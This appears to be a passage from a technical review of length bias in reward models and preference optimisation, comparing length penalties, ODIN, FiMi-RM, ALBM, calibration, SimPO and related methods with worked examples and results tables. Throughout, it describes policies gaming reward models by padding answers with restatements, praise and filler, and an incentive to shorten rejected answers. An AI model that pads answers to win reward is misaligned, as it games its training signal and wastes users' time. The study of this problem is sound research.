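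Another sample shows padding alongside an improvement. On a multiple-choice question about what a magnet can separate, the starting model wrongly chose paper and plastic cups. The trained policy correctly chose iron and aluminium nails, but explained at length why every other option was wrong.

*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* catalogues padding in 76 chat models available around the start of 2026. It uses 304 prompts that need only a short reply and counts the characters beyond a minimal sufficient answer. Common additions include restatements of the question, praise for it, and general caveats. Asked only to name the largest planet in the solar system, DeepSeek-V3.2 named Jupiter, then added accurate details about its diameter, mass, composition and Great Red Spot, and ended by repeating that Jupiter is the largest.

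The padding varied with the type of prompt. When a user asked for a single line of code, models often surrounded it with headings and explanations, or printed the code twice. When a message was too vague to answer, such as "help" or a row of dots, many models guessed what the user might want and wrote at length instead of asking a short question.

Among 57 models, newer ones tended to be slightly wordier, with a correlation of 0.21 between release date and excess length, but the spread was wide. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, had the lowest excess overall, and GPT-5 had the lowest on factual questions, at a median of 8.5 characters. Greater capability therefore does not have to lead to padding.

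The benchmark cannot show how much of this padding came from reward models, because it tests finished products without comparing versions trained on different rewards. Model uncertainty is another possible cause. In 2025 work cited in the benchmark paper, Zhang and colleagues found that models often write more than necessary when they are unsure, and that their verbose answers tend to be less accurate.

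Hedges are harder to classify as padding than greetings or repeated summaries. A stock warning attached to every answer is padding, but a caveat that reflects real doubt helps the reader judge how far to trust the answer. When Lamparth and colleagues penalised length during training, their policy's answers became more confident, but it answered fewer factual questions correctly.

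## Can the effect of length be taken out of the score?

The simplest defence against padding is a length penalty that charges the policy for every token. If an answer y to a prompt x has L tokens, the training algorithm uses

r(x, y) − λL

in place of the reward model's score r(x, y), where λ is the charge per token. The three replies about stale bread show how much depends on the size of the charge.

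| Charge per 100 tokens | A (concise) | B (padded) | C (more useful) | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 | C, B, A |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.6 | C, B, A |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.6 | C, A, B |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.6 | A, C, B |

Replies B and C are each 100 tokens longer than A, and they scored 0.4 and 1.0 points higher than A respectively. A length penalty above 0.4 points per 100 tokens puts A ahead of B. A penalty above 1.0 overcorrects, because it also puts A ahead of C. Any penalty between these limits gives the right order, with C first and B last.

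The range of length penalties that rank replies correctly depends on the prompt. Suppose another user asks how to make a sourdough starter, which takes a week of daily steps, and that full instructions are 400 tokens longer than a rough outline and score 1.2 points higher. That is 0.3 points per 100 extra tokens, so any penalty above that rate would rank the outline first. The question about stale bread needs a penalty above 0.4 points per 100 tokens, so no single rate can rank the replies to both questions correctly.

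A length penalty can rank answers correctly and still distort their length. With a bonus of a per token and a penalty of λ per token, the calculation in the previous section gives a change in average length of (a − λ) × s² / β. With the same values as before (a = 0.004, s = 50 and β = 0.1) and a penalty of 0.007 per token, the middle of the safe range for the bread question, the average answer becomes 75 tokens shorter. The drop would be smaller if longer answers also tended to have better content.

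The right length penalty also depends on the scale of the scores, which differs between reward models. On the benchmark RewardBench 2, the average gap between chosen and rejected answers is 2.8 points for a reward model from the research institute AllenAI and 10.7 points for Skywork-Qwen-8B, according to *One Bias After Another*. The same penalty per token would count almost four times as much in the AllenAI model's rankings.

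In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested a fixed length penalty on eight reward models. They subtracted 0.001 points per character, a value from a 2024 training recipe by Dong and colleagues. This is 0.4 points per 100 tokens, at about four characters per token. They then used the reward models to rank 184 chat systems and compared the rankings with public leaderboards. The penalty improved agreement in most cases, but it made almost no difference for Eurus-RM-7b. For internlm2-7b-reward, it reduced the rank correlation with the AlpacaEval 2 leaderboard from 0.89 to 0.72.

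### Penalising length during training

Singhal and colleagues tried to avoid the problem of scale by tying the charge to the spread of the rewards. Their penalised reward is

r′ = r + (1 − L / N) × σ,

where N is a length that answers should not exceed and σ is a moving average of the standard deviation of the rewards in each batch. The formula charges σ / N per token. With σ = 1 and N = 200, for example, the charge is 0.5 points per 100 tokens.

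*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) points out a flaw in this formula. To cancel the correlation between reward and length, the length penalty has to vary with their covariance, which changes as the policy's answers change. The standard deviation of the rewards can be large simply because the answers differ in quality, which doesn't justify a larger length penalty.

The penalty worked in only one of three settings. On WebGPT and Stack Exchange, the reward failed to rise during training. Singhal and colleagues had similar failures with other versions of the penalty, including one that applied only beyond a threshold length. They take the failures as further evidence that PPO depends on length. This explanation fits WebGPT, where only 2% of the original gain in reward was independent of length. It fits Stack Exchange less well, because about half of the gain there was independent of length.

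They also tried changing the preference data. They grouped pairs by the difference in length between the two answers, in steps of 10 tokens, and discarded pairs until the chosen answer was longer by a given amount as often as it was shorter by that amount. They also tried random pairing, which labels a rejected answer as better than an answer written for a different prompt. This trains the reward model to prefer answers that fit the question.

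The table gives the average length of each policy's answers and how often language-model judges preferred them to those of standard PPO.

| Policy | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100 tokens, 42% | 203 tokens, 42% | 59 tokens, 37% |
| Standard PPO | 230 tokens, 50% | 257 tokens, 50% | 94 tokens, 50% |
| Length penalty | training failed | training failed | 72 tokens, 44% |
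| KL penalty three times as strong | 120 tokens, 45% | 250 tokens, 45% | 97 tokens, 43% |
| Balanced data | no result | 148 tokens, 57% | 82 tokens, 44% |
| Random pairing | 139 tokens, 49% | 256 tokens, 58% | 112 tokens, 44% |

On RLCD, the length penalty removed nearly two thirds of the growth in length, but the policy lost about half of its improvement over the starting model. The judges may themselves favour longer answers, which could explain some of that loss.

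The best result came from balancing the Stack Exchange data so that length no longer predicted the label. The policy wrote shorter answers than the starting model, but they still won 57% of comparisons with those of standard PPO, which a judge's preference for long answers cannot explain. On WebGPT, balancing reduced the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, so the model had learned almost nothing from the balanced labels.

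Random pairing maintained or slightly improved accuracy on all three datasets and reduced the correlation between score and length, for example from 0.67 to 0.43 on RLCD. But the RLCD policy's answers grew longer than under standard PPO, so a weaker correlation in the reward model does not guarantee shorter answers from the policy.

### Estimating the bonus from the scores

Huang and colleagues' own method estimates the effect of length from scores that the reward model has already given. It needs no retraining and no new labels. They treat each score as a sum,

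r = q + b(L),

where q is the value of the content and b(L) is a bonus that depends only on length. The bonus need not grow in a straight line.

A simple estimate of b at any length is the average score of all answers of about that length. However, a narrow range of lengths contains too few answers, and a wide one blurs real changes in b. Huang and colleagues therefore use locally weighted regression. For each length, the procedure fits a straight line to the scores of answers of similar length, giving the closest ones the most weight, and uses the line's value at that length as the estimate of b. It then repeats the fit with less weight on answers whose scores lie far from the fitted curve. The calibrated score is the original score minus the estimate of b at the answer's length.

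If we use only the three bread replies, the average score is 2.0 at 100 tokens and 2.7 at 200 tokens. Subtracting the average for each reply's length gives A a score of 0, B −0.3 and C +0.3. This puts the replies in the right order without anyone having to choose a length penalty.

However, the result depends on the mix of answers. If every long answer were as useful as C, the average at 200 tokens would be 3.0, and A and C would tie at zero. The method assumes that longer and shorter answers are equally good on average. Where longer answers are usually better, the curve includes the value of their content, and the method subtracts that too. Huang and colleagues offer a constant that controls how much of the curve to remove, but someone has to decide how much of the effect of length is legitimate.

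They tested local regression on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 preference pairs. The benchmark results of 33 reward models rose by 3.1 points on average, with individual changes from −1.0 to +9.2. The fixed penalty of 0.001 per character raised them by 2.2 points. Local regression also reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.29 to 0.02. The fixed penalty reduced it only to 0.21, partly because it made some reward models favour short answers.

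In a training test, Huang and colleagues scored five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts and used the best and worst answer to each prompt as a preference pair for DPO. The table gives the results with FsfairX, one of their two reward models. It reports AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, which uses a statistical adjustment to estimate how often a policy would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's.

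| Policy | Measure | Before DPO | Original scores | Fixed charge | Local regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Win rate | 23.9% | 41.8% | 50.0% | 51.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | Characters | 1,967 | 2,404 | 1,989 | 1,867 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Win rate | 47.0% | 62.8% | 67.5% | 69.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Characters | 1,521 | 2,365 | 1,491 | 1,798 |

Most of the benefit came from correcting for length at all. The fixed penalty on length achieved about 85% of regression's improvement for Llama and 70% for Gemma, so the main advantage of regression is that it adapts to each reward model without tuning. Both corrections also reduced the drop in benchmark scores that DPO caused. The Gemma policy's average on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following fell from 63.7 to 58.9 with the original scores, but only to about 60.5 with the fixed penalty and 60.8 with regression.

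The calibration curve pools answers to many prompts, and in a later re-test it worked less well for choosing among answers to the same prompt.

### Fitting the curve while the reward model learns

Zhao and colleagues build the correction into the reward model. Their method, FiMi-RM, first trains the model on preference pairs as usual, so that it picks up the usual length bias. A small network then fits the curve described earlier, which relates the reward model's score to the token count.

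In the last stage, the reward model trains on

Bradley–Terry loss + |correlation between its scores and the fitted curve|.

The first term keeps the ranking close to the labels, and the second penalises any remaining resemblance to the curve. The effect of length on the scores changes as the reward model changes, so training alternates between the two networks, eight steps each, to let the small one track the remaining bias.

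For the reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B, the correction barely changed overall accuracy, which went from 70.1% to 69.8%, but it did change which pairs the model got wrong. Accuracy fell from 80.7% to 73.6% on pairs whose chosen answer was longer, and rose from 56.9% to 65.7% on the rest. These figures imply that the model gave the longer answer the higher score in about 57% of pairs, down from 65%. The corrected rate is close to the 58% of pairs in which the longer answer was the chosen one.

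Zhao and colleagues then compared several reward models by using each to pick the best of eight answers. They measured win rates against the starting model, controlling for length.

| Reward model | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.3%, 148 tokens | 62.9%, 179 tokens |
| Fixed charge per token | 69.2%, 144 tokens | 62.7%, 158 tokens |
| ODIN | 71.4%, 115 tokens | 63.5%, 168 tokens |
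| FiMi-RM | 72.6%, 125 tokens | 66.7%, 123 tokens |

FiMi-RM also did best when the reward models labelled pairs for DPO. With Qwen, it cut the policy's average answer from 254 to 174 tokens and raised the length-controlled win rate from 58.6% to 62.2%. The raw win rate rose too, from 61.7% to 67.3%, so the gain does not depend on the adjustment for length.

The comparison supports correcting for length inside the reward model, but it does not prove that the curved fit is responsible, because FiMi-RM and ODIN also differ in architecture and training schedule. Comparing FiMi-RM with a version of itself restricted to a straight-line fit would be a fairer test.

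### A separate score for length

ODIN leaves the form of the bonus to the reward model and gives it somewhere to go. The reward model has two output layers, or heads, that read the same internal representation. The quality head produces a score r_Q and the length head a score r_L. During training, their sum has to predict the preference labels:

loss = −log σ([r_Q + r_L] for the chosen answer − [r_Q + r_L] for the rejected answer).

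Nothing in this loss makes the two heads specialise, so ODIN adds a term,

|correlation of r_Q with length| − correlation of r_L with length,

which is smallest when the quality head ignores length and the length head follows it perfectly. Another term pushes the weight vectors of the two heads towards a right angle, so that they read different parts of the representation. The quality head could satisfy both terms by setting all its weights to zero, and the method prevents this by fixing the size of the weight vectors. When the policy trains, developers discard the length head and use r_Q alone.

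In its original test on OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations written and rated by volunteers, ODIN reduced the Kendall rank correlation between score and length from 0.42 to 0.01. Accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%.

Compared with the ordinary reward model, ODIN's accuracy fell from 86.8% to 82.4% on test pairs where the chosen answer was the longer one, and rose from 39.3% to 45.4% where it was the shorter one. Because the chosen answer was the longer one in 66% of pairs, these figures imply that ODIN still scored the longer answer higher in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary model. The correlation between length and score pools answers to different prompts, so it can be close to zero while the reward model still favours the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

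*ODIN* also introduced a way to compare policies whose responses differ in length. The researchers trained many policies with different settings and plotted each one's win score, as judged by GPT-4, against its average response length. For each reward model, they traced the Pareto front, which is the best score achieved at each length. A better training method raises this front, rather than just moving a policy along it to longer responses.

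By this measure, a constant penalty per token helped, but ODIN helped more. Its front was higher wherever the average answer had at least 210 tokens, roughly the length of the starting model's answers, even though the competing policies came from a larger search over settings, including length penalties and limits on extreme rewards. Eight college students compared policies whose answers were similar in length, and they also preferred those trained with ODIN, more strongly as the answers got longer. They were told to consider brevity, among other things. All of this work used Vicuna-7B, a chat model from 2023.

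Later studies that retrained ODIN on other data had mixed results. Zhao and colleagues found that it improved answers in most of their comparisons. Kim and colleagues found that it halved the length of the policy's answers, but the length-controlled win rate fell from 19.0% to 12.2%. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that ODIN made the reward model less accurate on WebGPT. They argue that both ODIN and balanced data overcorrect because they suppress length equally for every question.

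### Letting the prompt decide how much length counts

Bu and colleagues contrast two questions. A request to explain something as if to a five-year-old calls for detail, whereas someone who asks what makes garlic spicy may only want a direct answer. Their method, adaptive length bias mitigation (ALBM), keeps ODIN's two heads and adds a third that reads only the prompt:

r = r_Q + w(x) × r_L.

The weight w(x) sets how much the length score counts for prompt x. Unlike ODIN, ALBM keeps the length score during policy training.

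One study trained reward models on WebGPT data, starting from Vicuna-7B, and counted errors separately for pairs in which the longer answer was preferred and pairs in which the shorter one was.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Errors when the longer answer won | Errors when the shorter answer won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 44.3% | 37.2% |
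| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | −0.02 | 30.5% | 46.6% |

The two earlier methods greatly reduced errors on pairs won by the shorter answer, but more than doubled errors on the other pairs. ALBM made smaller changes in both directions and was slightly more accurate than the ordinary reward model.

A similar pattern appeared after PPO. Answers averaged 198 tokens from the starting model, 261 after training with the ordinary reward model, 228 with ALBM and 125 with balanced data. GPT-4o preferred the ALBM policy to the ordinary one in 37% of comparisons and the ordinary one in 28%, with ties in the rest. Against the ordinary policy, the policy trained on balanced data won 25% of comparisons and lost 45%, and the ODIN policy won 28% and lost 31%.

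The gain in accuracy did not carry over to other base models. With Llama-3-8B, the ordinary reward model scored 64.5% and ALBM 63.3%. With Vicuna-13B, the scores were 63.3% and 62.9%. ALBM was still more accurate than balanced data and ODIN with both models.

It is also uncertain whether ALBM can identify which questions need long answers. Bu and colleagues call a pair "length-neutral" if the shorter answer won and "length-sensitive" if the longer one did. These labels record the outcome of one comparison, which a factual error could have decided, so they are weak evidence of whether the question needs a long answer. A test on four kinds of online forum, including academic advice, cooking and law, provides better evidence. ALBM relied more on length in the forums where human ratings also followed length more closely. However, the policy can still exploit the length score, because for any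 prompt with a large weight, longer answers score higher whether or not the extra text is useful.

### Training on pairs of equal length

Kim and colleagues changed the training pairs, rather than adding terms to the loss, so that length could not help predict the label. They started from the length-biased pairs described earlier, whose ranking reversed when a rewrite changed only the length.

Suppose the reward model ranks a long answer A above a short answer B, but ranks B above A′, a version of A cut to B's length. Kim and colleagues conclude that A won because of its length, and add the pair (B, A′) to the training data with B as the preferred answer. They also create A″, an answer as long as A but with worse content, for example with important details missing. The pair (A, A″) trains the reward model to recognise better content when the lengths match. The dataset has about 412,000 pairs,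 split almost evenly between the two types.

The original reward model scored the shorter answer higher in only 24.9% of Chatbot Arena comparisons in which people had preferred a clearly shorter answer, and the retrained one did so in 49.3%. PPO with the retrained reward model produced a policy whose answers were 45% shorter than those from PPO with the original one. The policy's length-controlled win rate against Llama-2-7B-chat rose from 19.0% to 37.2%, while its ordinary win rate rose only from 28.5% to 32.6%.

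An accuracy of 49.3% is about what guessing would achieve. The reward model no longer consistently chose the longer answer, but these comparisons give no evidence that it could detect what made the shorter one better. Its average accuracy on the original RewardBench was 50.6%, and the other reward models in the study also scored close to 50%. Kim and colleagues conclude that their method preserves general performance, but reward models with scores this close to chance had little performance to preserve.

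The labels may also be wrong. A reversal shows that the reward model's ranking is sensitive to the rewriting, but it does not prove that B is the better answer. Shortening A may have removed something useful, or the reversal may be noise. In either case, training on the new pair reinforces a preference that no human judge expressed. The policy improved, which suggests that the data were useful overall, but human ratings of a sample of the new pairs would show how often the labels are wrong.

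### Reward models that penalise long answers

Some widely used reward models also overcorrect for length. In the mathematics test described earlier, from *One Bias After Another*, four newer models did worse on verbose answers. Three were from Skywork and one was from AllenAI, and all four were at or near the top of the RewardBench 2 ranking. The wrong answers in the test averaged 184 words, the concise right answers 171 and the verbose right answers 477.

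The AllenAI model chose the correct answer in 81.2% of cases when that answer was concise, but in only 56.2% when it was lengthened. The three Skywork models showed the same tendency to a lesser degree. *One Bias After Another* links this tendency to the models' training on data curated to remove the preference for verbose answers, but does not test the link by retraining a model on uncurated data.

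A reward model should arguably mark down an explanation nearly three times as long as necessary, but this one marked correct solutions down so far that wrong answers scored higher. Training with it could teach a policy to leave out necessary working, or to give a brief guess instead of a full solution.

On the more varied answers of RewardBench 2, however, the scores of all four newer models still rose with length, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. A reward model from the same Skywork series also doubled the length of chat answers in the experiments by Li and colleagues described earlier. The same reward model can therefore penalise length on one task and reward it on another. A single length penalty for all tasks would reduce the fault in chat but make the one in mathematics worse.

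### Removing a direction inside the reward model

*One Bias After Another* proposes a correction that can work both ways, without retraining. A reward model represents each answer internally as a long list of numbers, the vector h, which the final layer converts into a score. The researchers collected these vectors for verbose and concise versions of correct solutions, subtracted the average concise vector from the average verbose one, and scaled the result to length one. This gives a direction p that points from concise towards verbose text. They then removed the part of each answer's vector that lies along p:

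h_new = h − (p · h) p.

If the final layer is linear, with weights w, the effect on the score is

r_new = r − (p · h)(w · p).

The factor p · h measures how verbose the answer is in the reward model's representation, and w · p measures how much the reward model rewards verbosity. The correction lowers the scores of verbose answers relative to concise ones when w · p is positive, and raises them when it is negative, as in a reward model that penalises length. The same formula therefore applies without anyone deciding in advance whether a reward model favours or penalises verbosity.

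The table shows how often each reward model preferred the right answer before and after the correction.

| Reward model | Concise right answer | Verbose right answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

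The correction recovered most of the accuracy the AllenAI model had lost on verbose answers, without reducing its accuracy on concise ones. It removed DeBERTa's preference for verbose answers, but showed that the model could not distinguish right solutions from wrong ones. It had little effect on Skywork-Llama-8B.

The correction reduced average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. DeBERTa (2.2 points) and the AllenAI model (1.9 points) lost the most. The AllenAI model's correlation between score and length on that benchmark rose from 0.37 to 0.44. A successful correction should raise this correlation in a reward model that underrates long answers, so zero is the wrong target for such a model.

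One direction may not capture everything a reward model represents about length. A simple classifier could use the AllenAI model's internal vectors to tell verbose answers from concise ones almost perfectly before the correction, but did no better than chance afterwards. In the smallest Skywork model, the classifier still scored 0.77 after the correction (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

The method is also harder to apply to open-ended questions, which have no fixed correct answer to rewrite. For a best-of-64 test on AlpacaEval prompts, the researchers defined the direction p by comparing the two longest and two shortest of 64 sampled answers to each prompt. Those answers differ in content as well as length, so removing p may also remove credit for useful detail. For four of the five reward models, the answers chosen after the correction beat those chosen before it, with length-controlled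 win rates between 51.5% and 54.4%. The correction made the AllenAI model's choices worse, with a win rate of 46.2%. Before the correction, that model already gave slightly lower scores to longer answers to the same prompt.

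## What happens when rewards are divided by length?

A length penalty requires a rate, and the right rate differs between prompts. Dividing by length seems to avoid that choice by turning a total into an amount per token, though the result depends on the quantity being divided. A reward model's score has no natural zero, so dividing it by length is arbitrary. Dividing the log-probabilities in DPO-style training is easier to justify because they have a natural zero.

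### Dividing a reward model's score

The three replies about stale bread show the problem.

| Reply | Length | Score | Score per token | Score minus 3 | Per token after subtracting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (concise) | 100 | 2.0 | 0.020 | −1.0 | −0.010 |
| B (padded) | 200 | 2.4 | 0.012 | −0.6 | −0.003 |
| C (more useful) | 200 | 3.0 | 0.015 | 0.0 | 0.000 |

Dividing the original scores by length gives the order A, C, B. The padded reply, B, drops to last place as intended, but the division overcorrects by also putting the useful reply, C, below the concise one, A. Because C is twice as long as A, it would need an original score above 4.0 to rank first.

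Subtracting 3 from every score leaves the Bradley–Terry probabilities unchanged, but after division the order becomes C, B, A, with padded answers ranked above concise ones. Dividing by length favours longer answers whenever scores are negative. For example, an answer that scores −1.0 at 100 tokens gets −0.010 per token, but if filler doubles its length without changing its score, it gets −0.005.

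Subtracting any constant between 1.0 and 1.6 puts these replies in the right order. Subtracting 1.3, for example, gives C 0.0085, A 0.0070 and B 0.0055. But this range depends on the prompt, as does the safe range for a length penalty. Dividing a score by length therefore has a fixed meaning only if the score's zero point does. The same applies to averaging a process reward model's step scores.

### Why DPO is sensitive to length

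A log-probability of zero means certainty, and a log-ratio of zero means that the policy and the starting model agree. Apart from the prompt's constant, DPO's implicit reward is a sum of log-ratios over the tokens of the answer:

r(x, y) = β × Σₜ log [π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) / π₀(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)].

If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01, the sum rises by 1 for a 100-token answer and by 2 for a 200-token one. *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report on a small language model, points out that the gap between the sums for two answers of different lengths therefore partly reflects length. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) adds that longer answers receive larger updates and can dominate training.

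*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of preference datasets, calls DPO "inherently length-normalized", which implies that it needs no correction for length. This is partly right, because a long answer has a low total probability under both the model being trained and the starting model, and the ratio of the two cancels this out. Every answer therefore starts training with a reward of zero. Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) accept in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* that the starting model provides some normalisation, but note that the variance of the log-ratio still grows with length.

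In practice, DPO lengthens answers. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023) reported this for the Tülu 2 models. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) studied it with Pythia 2.8B, a small open model. In the HH dialogues, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In a set of Reddit summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. DPO amplified these small differences, producing answers about twice as long as those in the data.

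Park and colleagues also calculated the implicit reward of individual answers. This reward had little or no correlation with length on the training data, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variance on answers that the trained policies wrote. Checking the reward only on the original preference pairs would therefore have missed the bias.

### Subtracting length inside DPO

Park and colleagues' remedy subtracts rather than divides. They add a length penalty of α per token to the KL-penalised objective and repeat the DPO derivation. The best policy is now proportional to

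π₀(y | x) × exp([r(x, y) − αL] / β),

where L is the answer's length. Solving for r gives the usual log-ratio plus αL, and the Bradley–Terry formula then gives

loss = −log σ(β log [π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)] − β log [π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)] + α(L_chosen − L_rejected)).

The extra term changes how much the policy learns from each pair. At the start of training both log-ratios are zero, so ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. With α = 0.01, a pair whose chosen answer is 100 tokens longer gets a weight of σ(−1) = 0.27, because length already accounts for part of the preference. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73.

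This length-regularised DPO kept answers much closer to their original length. GPT-4, as judge, gave them slightly more wins on dialogue and slightly fewer on summaries than it gave ordinary DPO answers, but neither difference was statistically significant. But regularised policies with a weak KL penalty had win rates nearly 20% higher on dialogue and nearly 15% higher on summaries than ordinary DPO policies with a strong one, whose answers were about as long. A strong KL penalty can also shorten answers, but it prevents other improvements.

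The method still needs someone to choose α, so it has the same difficulty as any fixed length penalty.

### Averaging the log-probabilities

Length-normalised DPO keeps the starting model but divides each log-ratio by the length of its answer:

loss = −log σ((β / L_chosen) log [π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)] − (β / L_rejected) log [π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)]).

If both answers have length L, dividing by length gives ordinary DPO with β / L in place of β. This changes the strength of training but can't correct for length, because the two lengths are the same. Developers have to choose a much larger β to compensate for the division. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) multiplies the original β by a reference length, the median across pairs of the two answers' average length. With an original β of 0.05 and a reference length of 200 tokens, the new β is 10.

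Division also breaks part of DPO's derivation. The prompt's constant doesn't cancel when it is divided by two different lengths. Length-normalised DPO leaves the constant out, so the proof that DPO finds the best policy under the KL-penalised objective no longer applies. The method has to be justified by other arguments or by its results.

SimPO goes further and removes the starting model. Its reward is β times the average log-probability per token, and its loss is

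loss = −log σ((β / L_chosen) log π(chosen) − (β / L_rejected) log π(rejected) − γ).

Averaging matters more here because no starting model offsets the low probability of long text. Suppose every token has a log-probability of −1. A chosen answer of 200 tokens then totals −200, and a rejected answer of 100 tokens totals −100. A loss based on these totals would push the policy to raise the probability of long text until the gap closed. Dividing by length gives both answers the same score of −1.

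Another reason for averaging, according to Meng and colleagues, is that the average log-probability is closer to what guides generation. After DPO training, the rejected answer had the higher average log-probability in almost half of the pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly.

The constant γ is a target margin. One model was trained with β = 2.0 and γ = 1.6, so the chosen answer reaches the target when its average log-probability is γ / β = 0.8 higher than the rejected answer's. Its tokens are then about 2.2 times as probable, on a geometric average. Below that margin, training still pushes strongly to widen the gap, even if the policy already ranks the pair correctly. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) warns that this pressure applies whether or not the chosen answer is factually grounded.

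The loss also controls only the gap between the chosen and rejected answers. *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model* (2025) notes that the chosen answer can become less probable as long as the rejected one's probability falls more. SimPO has no KL penalty to limit such changes, so Meng and colleagues relied on a small learning rate and varied data. They acknowledge that a policy could in principle reach a low loss while its answers degenerate.

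### A derivation, and what it assumes

Malladi (2024), in *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning*, tries to derive length normalisation from a model of the annotator. She considers preference data labelled by a language model that favours long answers, and assumes that its reward grows in proportion to length:

r_LM(x, y) = L × r*(x, y).

Here r* is the reward the policy should learn, without the length effect. Malladi defines it as the policy's average log-probability, log π(y | x) / L, and applies the logistic function to the difference between the two answers' values. Maximising the logarithm of the result gives SimPO's objective with β = 1 and no target margin.

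She acknowledges that she worked backwards from length normalisation, that other algorithms might suit the same setting equally well, and that nothing guarantees that r* follows the Bradley–Terry model. The derivation also doesn't establish how the annotator's reward relates to what people want.

Multiplying an average log-probability by length also makes longer answers score lower, because the average is never positive. This is the opposite of the bias that Malladi set out to model. Adding a large enough constant to r* fixes this, and the constant cancels in the final loss.

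The assumption that reward grows in proportion to length is harder to defend. If an annotator's reward flattens as answers get longer, as in the curve Zhao and colleagues fitted, dividing by length overcorrects for long answers. The derivation is most persuasive for short answers with machine-made labels.

### Predictable filler raises an average

Suppose the policy gives each of ten tokens a log-probability of −2, so the sum is −20 and the average is −2. Adding ten predictable filler tokens at −0.2 each, such as a stock closing sentence, lowers the sum to −22 but raises the average to −1.1. With β = 2, this filler raises the SimPO reward by 1.8, which is more than the target margin of 1.6 in the example above.

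SimPO usually trains on a fixed set of answers, so the policy can't increase this reward simply by writing filler. Filler in a chosen answer makes its reward high from the start, so the policy learns less from that pair. If the filler is in the rejected answer, training pushes harder to lower that answer's reward, which discourages padding. Padding is a more direct risk if a developer samples several answers and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability.

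Filler has a different effect in length-normalised DPO. If the policy and the starting model assign filler tokens the same probabilities, the tokens' log-ratios are zero, so they pull the average towards zero. This lowers a good answer's score and raises a bad one's. For example, ten tokens with log-ratios of +0.5 average 0.5, but adding ten filler tokens reduces the average to 0.25. If the original log-ratios are −0.5, the same filler raises the average to −0.25.

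### Cutting rejected answers short

Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) describe in *REFA* a shortcut that follows from the same property of averages. They conjecture that for some coherent answers, the average uncertainty per token falls as the answer gets longer. This is plausible because the next words are easier to guess once a text has settled on a topic and direction. Their measurements with Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B show this trend.

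Training with SimPO lowers the average log-probability of rejected answers. If longer answers tend to have higher averages, ending an answer sooner is one way to lower its average. In the example above, removing the ten predictable tokens lowers the average from −1.1 back to −2. The policy could therefore satisfy the objective by cutting rejected answers short, without learning what was wrong with them.

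The argument shows that there is an incentive, but it doesn't show that training follows it. Rejected answers in a fixed dataset do not get shorter. The policy can only change probabilities, including the probability of the end-of-sequence token, which stops generation. In their proof, Gupta and colleagues assume the conjecture and treat length as something that training can vary directly.

Their remedy acts on the end-of-sequence token. For each answer, they add to the loss

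λ × P(end at L) × max(0, T − L),

where P(end at L) is the probability of stopping where the answer stops, and T is the length of the longest answer to the same prompt. If that answer has 300 tokens, a 100-token one incurs a penalty of 200λ times its probability of stopping. The longest answer incurs none.

This penalty applies to preferred answers as well as rejected ones, so it also makes a good short answer less likely to end. In the paper's experiments, raising λ made answers longer, and a moderate value gave the best win rates. Too strong a penalty could bring back the padding that length normalisation is meant to prevent. For applications that need brevity, the paper offers a version that makes stopping more likely and another that steers answers towards a token budget. The budget version worked as intended, but enforcing the budget too strictly reduced the length-controlled win rate.

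### Results from 2024

Meng and colleagues compared the methods on two Mistral-7B and two Llama-3-8B models. The "base" models had only been fine-tuned on example conversations, and the "instruct" models were their developers' finished chat versions. Each cell shows the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 and the average response length in characters.

| Starting model | DPO | Length-regularised DPO | SimPO |
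|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral base | 15.1%, 1,477 | 17.4%, 1,335 | 21.5%, 1,868 |
| Mistral instruct | 26.8%, 1,808 | 27.3%, 1,784 | 32.1%, 2,193 |
| Llama 3 base | 18.2%, 1,585 | 17.6%, 1,529 | 22.0%, 1,795 |
| Llama 3 instruct | 40.3%, 1,883 | 41.1%, 1,854 | 44.7%, 1,825 |

SimPO had the highest win rate with all four models, but with three of them it also produced the longest answers, up to 26% longer than DPO's. Meng and colleagues argue that SimPO exploits length very little, because its length-controlled win rate is consistently higher than its raw one. But in their own figures for Mistral instruct, the raw rate was 34.8%, above the length-controlled 32.1%.

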